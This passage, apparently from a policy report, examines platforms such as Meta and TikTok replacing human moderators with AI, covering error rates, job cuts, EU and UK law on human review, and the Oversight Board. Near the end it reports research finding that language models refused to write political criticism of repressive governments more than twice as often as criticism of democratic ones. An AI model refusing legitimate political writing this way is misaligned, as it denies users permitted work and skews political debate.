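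InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, says Reuters spoke to more than 20 people and saw internal documents that recorded a 40% rise in major technical incidents and possible data leaks, and a 70% rise in the time staff spent fixing them. Meta told Reuters that it had never planned to dismiss 60% of all employees, and that the figure came from scenarios for particular units and included transfers. The investigation covers the whole company and supports the claim that Meta cut staff before AI could reliably do their work, but it doesn't measure moderation accuracy.

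Meta's employees know more about some changes, such as the loss of a team, than readers of the company's public reports do. They are less reliable on how well the models perform, because they don't see a random sample of decisions. The cases that reach them are often ones that went wrong, and the number of these can rise because the models have got worse or because fewer people are left to fix mistakes. Employees who talk to journalists may also fear for their jobs, which gives them an interest in the outcome. Meta's interest is equally strong, and unlike its staff, it can choose which tests to publish.

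APC supports its warning about South Asia with the example of X, which dismantled much of its safety team after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common, and those for transgender people 62% more common. However, X also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so the increases don't show what staff cuts alone would do at Meta.

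### What Meta's published error rates show

Meta's own audits partly test the staff's claim that more harmless posts were being removed. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* cited earlier puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. If the newer models had caused a large rise in false removals by then, these figures should have fallen.

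Meta's precision figures may not be sensitive enough to show whether decisions have worsened on the cases that people used to review. Meta calculates precision for its software and reviewers together, so many easy automated removals can mask worse decisions on those cases. The global average can also hide short failures and poor results in one language. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If mistakes doubled for one week in a 13-week quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 8%.

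The figures for violations that stay up are less favourable. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about a third while the models were taking over reviews. More violations may have been getting through, but users may also have shared more violent material, or Meta may have become better at recognising it in samples. The company had said in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that measure violations miss the same ones as the models that remove them, the figure will leave those violations out.

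### What would settle the disagreement

Meta could resolve much of this with data it probably already has. Its auditors relabel samples of removed posts. If they also recorded whether a classifier, a language model or a person removed each post, Meta could publish the precision of all three. A fair comparison would also need language models and people to judge the same random cases, because reviewers who receive only the hardest posts will look less accurate than they are. Policy experts would have to decide the correct answers without seeing either decision.

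The results would have to list false removals and missed violations separately for each policy and language, and give the model's name and the test date. Checking Meta's promise to deploy a system only when it outperforms current methods also requires this detail, because an average across many systems can't show whether each one met that condition.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and models 8.7%, which is 13% less often. With separate random samples, Meta would need about 7,900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an increase in the error rate from 10% to 13.5% in one language, it would need about 1,300 from each in that language. It would usually need fewer if reviewers and models judged the same posts. Checking this many decisions is a lot of work in a small language, but very little overall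 for a company that acts on millions of posts.

Accuracy figures wouldn't address the complaint that users can't reach anybody. Meta would have to publish how many ban appeals human reviewers decided, how long those appeals took, and how often the reviewers reversed the ban. It would also have to audit some of the failed appeals, since a low reversal rate could mean either that the bans were right or that reviewers upheld them too readily.

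### TikTok's job cuts

On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that most of the cuts would affect the trust and safety department, which also covers the Middle East and Latin America. TikTok had already cut 300 jobs in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany, along with teams in Asia and Africa. Israel says 300 moderators in London lost their jobs in August 2025, while Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, says TikTok announced a plan that month to lay off hundreds.

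The number of TikTok's EU moderators fell by more than 2,600 between October 2024 and the first half of 2026. The two EU cuts before the Irish announcement explain at most about a sixth of that fall. The rest may have come from a drop in contractors, people who left without being replaced, or changes in who counts as a moderator.

TikTok's main argument for relying on AI is that software already does 97% of the work, by the company's own count. But Israel treats AI as a pretext for some of the cuts and reports that platforms are also moving work to countries with lower costs. If a contractor abroad takes over a Dublin moderator's cases, the European team shrinks but people still decide the same number of cases, so headcounts in Europe don't measure how much work TikTok has automated. The quality of decisions may also change if the new reviewer knows less about the language or local politics.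 TikTok did not answer Israel's questions.

The Irish plan also affects more than the people who review routine posts. In an open letter, the union Data-CWU said the jobs at risk included those of specialists who write the rules, experts on particular markets and languages, and staff who deal with child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. These people would be expected to handle hard cases and check the models. The union is trying to save its members' jobs, so it has reason to emphasise the most important ones. Its list is still more specific than a total of 667, and TikTok could respond by publishing how many jobs of each type it is keeping.

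The union expected the first dismissals in early August. The cuts came while the European Commission was accusing TikTok of failing to protect minors from bullying and possible predators, which are both hard to judge from a single post. Elton reports that former moderators were still fighting the cuts in November 2026.

### Moderators as trainers

Reviewers can help train a model without moving to a training job. According to heise online, Meta's language models learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals. These decisions include cases in which a person corrected the earlier system's mistake, but not mistakes that nobody appealed.

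As models take over more decisions, human reviewers produce fewer new examples to train them on. If reviewers used to decide 100,000 cases of some type each month and Meta cuts that by 90%, they decide only 10,000. That may be plenty for a common violation in English. But if 1% of the cases were in a particular language, the number of new decisions in that language would drop from 1,000 a month to 100, spread over every kind of violation. Meta would then have to pay people to label posts specifically for training, which would use up some of the savings.

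Displaced moderators could in principle do this work, since they know the policy and have seen how people evade it, but the large transfer into labelling at Meta in 2026 involved engineers. Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to labelling data for AI training, and that some of those teams struggled without the engineers' specialised knowledge. Meta's contract moderators faced the imminent end of their employers' contracts.

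### Whether reviewers see less disturbing material

Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators see pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Companies have often left this work to contractors. In Kenya, for example, Meta used the contractor Sama, which has faced accusations of mistreating its poorly paid moderators. Automation could spare people from seeing much of this material, and Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work that suits AI.

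How much disturbing material each reviewer sees depends on which cases the model takes and how many reviewers remain. In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers start with 2,000 cases a day, a tenth of them disturbing, and a model then takes half of the cases.

| | Cases left for people | Disturbing cases | Reviewers | Disturbing cases per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
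| Model takes only harmless posts, all staff stay | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Model takes only harmless posts, half the staff leave | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Model takes most disturbing posts too, half the staff leave | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

Meta's use of language models in 2025 resembles the second and third rows. The models removed posts from the review queue when they were very unlikely to break the rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on likelier violations. A reviewer with the same daily target would then see more disturbing posts and fewer harmless ones in between. Meta's 2026 plan for graphic content is closer to the last row, but the remaining 50 cases might still be the worst to review, because the model can't decide them from a brief look at the images.

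TikTok's figures don't show which of these happened there. The 60% fall in graphic videos that its moderators removed during 2024 is a total for the whole workforce. If the number of moderators handling such videos had halved over the same period, each would have removed only 20% fewer on average.

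## Legal texts and arguments on which decisions people must make

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform may let software remove a post or ban an account, but it may not leave the user's appeal to software alone. The UK has no equally general rule.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The DSA doesn't require a person to take part in a first decision, but platforms must disclose their use of automation and let users contest the result. Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe its automated decision-making. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to give the user its reasons and say whether it used automation. Article 15 requires the accuracy indicators discussed earlier, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language and describe their qualifications.

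Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a removal, a ban or a decision to leave up something they reported. The platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" (as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman) and may not rely on automation alone. It must also give the user reasons for its decision.

This wording leaves open how much the staff have to do. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, a study of the EU rules on human involvement, cites one view that anything from qualified moderators to a court-like body would satisfy Article 20. Another view, from Griffin and Stallman, is that the article calls for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff more than for a large number of reviewers. Under that reading, a model might answer most complaints while experts checked samples and corrected the system.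 That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the second half of the clause, because a complaint that no person opened appears to have been decided solely by automated means.

### A reviewer who confirms decisions in seconds

An appeal decision may not satisfy the EU rules if the reviewer simply clicks "confirm" on the model's verdict after five seconds. A person took part, so on a literal reading the decision wasn't solely automated. But "supervision" implies a real power to change the result, and there would be little point in requiring qualified staff if they exercised no judgement. Vargas Penagos also concludes that rubber-stamping doesn't necessarily satisfy the rules.

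Speed alone doesn't settle the question. The Snapchat moderators in the experiment described earlier needed only about 18 seconds to judge a short post. A reviewer may be able to recognise a banned symbol in five seconds, but can't read a user's explanation and a year of account history in that time.

A better test of human review is whether the reviewer corrects the model's mistakes. If the model was wrong in 100 of 1,000 appealed cases and the reviewer reverses five decisions, at least 95 mistakes remain. A regulator could ask what the reviewer saw, whether the reviewer could reverse a decision without a manager's approval, and how often reviewers corrected known errors in a reference set. Authority to disagree isn't enough, because people often accept a model's wrong suggestions.

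Cost is a weak excuse for such quick reviews. Users appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years. At 1,600 working hours a year each, about 860 full-time reviewers across all platforms could have spent one minute on every appeal, and about 4,300 could have spent five. TikTok alone reported 3,738 EU moderators in 2026. Cost is a much better argument against human review of every first decision, because platforms make far more of those than they receive appeals.

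One report suggests that software alone rejected the appeal of the couple in Portugal who lost their Meta accounts. If that is right, they would have a strong complaint under Article 20.

### Stricter rules for some kinds of content

Other EU laws add duties for particular subjects.

| Law | Where it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Disputes over blocked or removed uploads | Human review |
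| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Technical tools that a platform uses against terrorist content | Safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Suspending a media service or restricting its content | Reasons in advance and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis |

The terrorist content regulation also gives platforms one hour to obey an authority's removal order. Vargas Penagos reports criticism that this deadline encourages automation. The Media Freedom Act doesn't mention human reviewers, but an editor's reply is of little use unless a person or an automated system can consider it before the platform acts.

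The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but content moderation isn't on its high-risk list. The European Commission can extend the list.

### When data-protection law covers an account ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An account ban can meet each part of this test. The platform processes posts that it can link to an identifiable user, and the ban is plainly a decision. Vargas Penagos argues that the ban also has a legal effect because it enforces or ends the user's contract with the platform. That reasoning would also cover the removal of a single comment. The case is stronger for a ban that closes someone's business, because that effect would count as significant even without the contract argument.

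When a person approves a ban, it is less clear whether the decision is "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation to ban an account could be an automated decision even if a moderator approves it. Having a reviewer spend five seconds on each case might therefore not take a platform outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

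A ban that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful, because the article allows automated decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos considers the DSA to be such a law. That is disputable, because the DSA regulates automated moderation without expressly authorising automated bans, and it leaves data-protection law in force. A platform could instead argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the user. In that case, the GDPR gives the user the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Either way, the user is entitled to some human involvement after the ban, but not necessarily before it.

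The rules are stricter when a decision is based on data that reveal a person's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, as many posts do. Such a decision can be fully automated only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest grounded in law. A fully automated ban for posts about religion is therefore harder to justify than one for spam.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

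The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and operate a complaints procedure, but it has no general rule that a person must help decide complaints. Users may have a separate claim under data-protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and allows more automated decisions, but people can still ask for human intervention in significant decisions about them. The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it, so it addresses rubber-stamping more explicitly than the DSA does.

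Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. According to a UK government memorandum, the codes aren't mandatory, but a platform that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties. The measures include training and resourcing moderation teams and making it easy to complain, according to Ofcom's *Volume 2*.

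Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), many services should use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Human moderators should review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches, but Ofcom doesn't set a percentage. To set the proportion, a platform should consider how much it trusts the technology, how severe the harm to the people shown could be, and how a wrong decision would affect the user who posted the image. These factors are close to the quantities in the basic rule for escalation: the chance of error, the harm from a missed violation and the harm from a false removal.

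Some hashes in these databases are unverified because nobody had confirmed that the image was abusive when its hash was uploaded. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the image before treating it as illegal. This review could stop the software from removing every copy of a harmless holiday photo that someone had submitted by mistake. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put their measures against intimate image abuse in place.

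In November, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended further automation through hash matching for terrorism content and technology that detects previously unknown child sexual abuse images. These measures still had to pass Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against a broader range of harms.

The Act also includes duties for the largest services to apply their terms consistently, and not to remove posts or ban users except as those terms allow. Ofcom's *Volume 4* (2026), a July consultation, covers how companies can comply. These duties can expose an arbitrary ban, but they apply equally whether a person or software makes the decision.

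Ofcom's main cases in 2026 have been about other duties. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports fines of £600,000 and £80,000 for companies that failed to keep children away from pornography, and £540,000 for the message board 4chan, partly over its risk assessment and terms of service. None of these fines depended on whether a person had reviewed a post. Ofcom (2026) also says that X has begun sending quarterly reports on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. Digital Policy Alert records that in October Ofcom narrowed a separate investigation of X to illegal content and reporting duties.

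Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened on October 6, could matter more for automation because the Act requires a platform to carry out a new assessment before it significantly changes how its service operates. Replacing a large share of human reviews with models might well be such a change.

### What human-rights standards add

The DSA requires platforms to act diligently, objectively and proportionately, and to handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way, but it doesn't define these words. Vargas Penagos interprets them through human-rights law, especially judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and finds that they affect who should review a case and what that person must be able to do.

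Proportionality is the clearest reason to involve people in serious cases. The Court considers how fair the procedure was when it judges whether a restriction on speech was proportionate, so a heavier penalty calls for better safeguards. Vargas Penagos writes that human involvement may be crucial when, for example, a platform suspends or terminates an account.

Avoiding discrimination requires reviewers who can recognise a biased decision, have the authority to reverse it and report patterns of bias to the people who improve the model. Avoiding arbitrariness means giving convincing reasons and limiting discretion, for human reviewers as much as for software. Complex cases may reasonably take longer, but a journalist's complaint should be handled early because news loses its value quickly.

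The diligence expected of a company depends on its size and means. A platform that trains its own models can be expected to involve subject experts, while Reddit's reliance on volunteers could remain acceptable. Vargas Penagos accepts full automation for uncontroversial subjects and where the software is accurate enough to avoid excessive removals.

Many of these judgments concern states and courts, not private companies. They are a reasonable guide because the DSA requires platforms to take fundamental rights into account, but they don't make every fair-trial rule binding on Facebook. They also set no standard for how long a review should take or how many appeals a reviewer can fairly decide in a day.

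### Accuracy or legitimacy

In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that accuracy is a misleading goal for moderation as a whole. Huang says platforms should be accurate, quick and transparent in easy cases, but should justify their decisions and let users participate in hard ones. The argument fits contested cases best, because the losing side has little reason to accept a decision on the strength of an accuracy score but might accept one that answered its objections.

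Vargas Penagos gives the example of a Pakistani politician who, in a May 2023 speech to parliament, called for the hanging of public officials, himself included. A news outlet's video of the speech was shared about 20,000 times on Facebook, and Meta's software flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy experts then decided to leave the video up, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed. A test of accuracy would mark one of the first two reviewers wrong, but the Board's published reasons are more useful because they can guide later decisions about heated political speeches.

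The same case supports the main reply to Huang, that people are inconsistent too. They also seldom explain their decisions. A moderator typically picks a policy label, and the user gets a standard notice. A language model can write a specific explanation for every decision. Huang sees explanations as one of the models' main contributions, along with separating easy cases from hard ones, finding context for reviewers and helping users take part.

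This reply refutes the idea that a decision is legitimate merely because a person made it, but it doesn't show that a model's decision is legitimate. A model's explanation can be wrong even when its decision is right, as with the crematorium meme discussed earlier. A consistent model may also make the same mistake for every user. When two human reviewers disagree, they are inconsistent, but the user at least has a chance of a different decision on appeal.

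Some people want a human to make the decision because a model can't take responsibility for it. Griffin and Stallman argue that a platform doesn't need to add a reviewer just to have someone to blame, because the DSA already makes companies accountable. They think improving the system and giving users justifications they can understand are better reasons to involve people.

Participation is easier to test than responsibility. A platform could submit each wrongly decided appeal twice, with and without a relevant explanation from the user, such as evidence that a post was satire. If the explanation never changed the result, users would have no real part in the decision, whether a person or an AI read their appeals.

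### The Oversight Board on Meta's models

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board to review some of its moderation decisions. The Board's co-chairs responded within days to Meta's March 2026 announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped that the new models would wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data. They also welcomed the prospect of sparing reviewers some of the worst material.

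They worried that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with fast-moving crises. They also objected to models deciding what people may say unless human rights are central to the models' design. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and called for regular audits and independent oversight. They didn't name any type of decision that only people should make. The Board has an interest in independent oversight, since it offered to do some of the assessment itself.

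In June, the Oversight Board published *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban. It received more than 750 public comments, many from users who said that Meta had banned them without a clear reason or that nobody had looked at their appeals. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Like the petition described earlier, the comments can't show how common these problems are.

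The Board replied that an appeal isn't effective if the company reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. Users should be able to give written reasons, and companies should prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially when a single offence leads to a ban. The Board also wanted companies to tell users what part automation played and to publish figures on bans by rule, region and language. These are principles, not formal recommendations, which the Board didn't make because it considered the case a pilot. Under its rules, users still can't appeal to the Board about their own bans.

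The Board also found that Meta's criteria for the most serious bans, such as "user behavior and recent activity", were so broad that different human reviewers could reach unjustifiably different results. It asked for a more detailed but flexible framework.

The case also shows a limit of putting people mainly at the appeal stage. Better appeals for banned users wouldn't have protected the journalist, because Meta failed to review the threats promptly and acted only after she complained to employees she knew.

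In July the Board addressed political bias in language models. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that models refused to produce political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The research tested only what models would write, but a model with the same bias could also remove posts criticizing a repressive government by treating them as violations. A platform should test for this before using a model to moderate political speech.

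### Legal consequence or model confidence

A platform could send a case to a person because the consequences are serious or because the model's confidence is low. The hypothetical cases below show where these approaches differ if the first sends every permanent ban to a person and the second sends every case with confidence below 90%.

| Proposed action | Model's confidence | Person decides under the consequence rule | Person decides under the confidence rule |
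|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a spam comment | 99% | No | No |
| Remove a borderline insult | 60% | No | Yes |
| Ban a business account for suspected fraud | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Ban an account for child abuse material | 98% | Yes | No |

The last case is difficult. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, 20 of every 1,000 such bans are wrong. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time would reject about 19 of those 20 bans, but would also leave about 49 real offenders with their accounts. Even if reviews were free, this would be worthwhile only if a mistaken ban did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a missed offender, which is hard to argue for child abuse material. A rule based on consequences therefore supports human review here only if mistaken bans are especially harmful, reviewers are more accurate, or there is a reason other than accuracy to involve people, such as giving the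 user a hearing.

An appeal changes this calculation. Suppose the model bans 1,000 accounts with 98% confidence, and 20 of the bans are wrong. If 15 of the wrongly banned users and 85 of the correctly banned users appeal, 15% of the appealed bans are wrong. The same reviewer would make about five mistakes in these 100 cases, compared with the model's 15. The confidence rule would still leave these cases to the model, because the model's score doesn't reflect the appeal. This is a practical argument for Article 20's approach, which depends on a complaint rather than on that score.

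Some mistakes never lead to a complaint. Five wrongly banned users in the example never appealed, but they would have had a review under a consequence rule that required a person to check each ban before it took effect. Complaints and rules for bans give little protection to contested posts whose removal seems minor, even if thousands of such removals together restrict a political debate.

The two boundaries also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. A user or regulator can find out whether a person reviewed a ban, but platforms usually keep their confidence thresholds secret, and a 90% threshold may mean something different after a platform changes its model. A company could reduce its human reviews by deploying a model that was more confident but no more accurate. Ofcom's measure on intimate images combines confidence with consequences and asks platforms to review the technology's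 performance at least every six months, which would give a regulator something to inspect.
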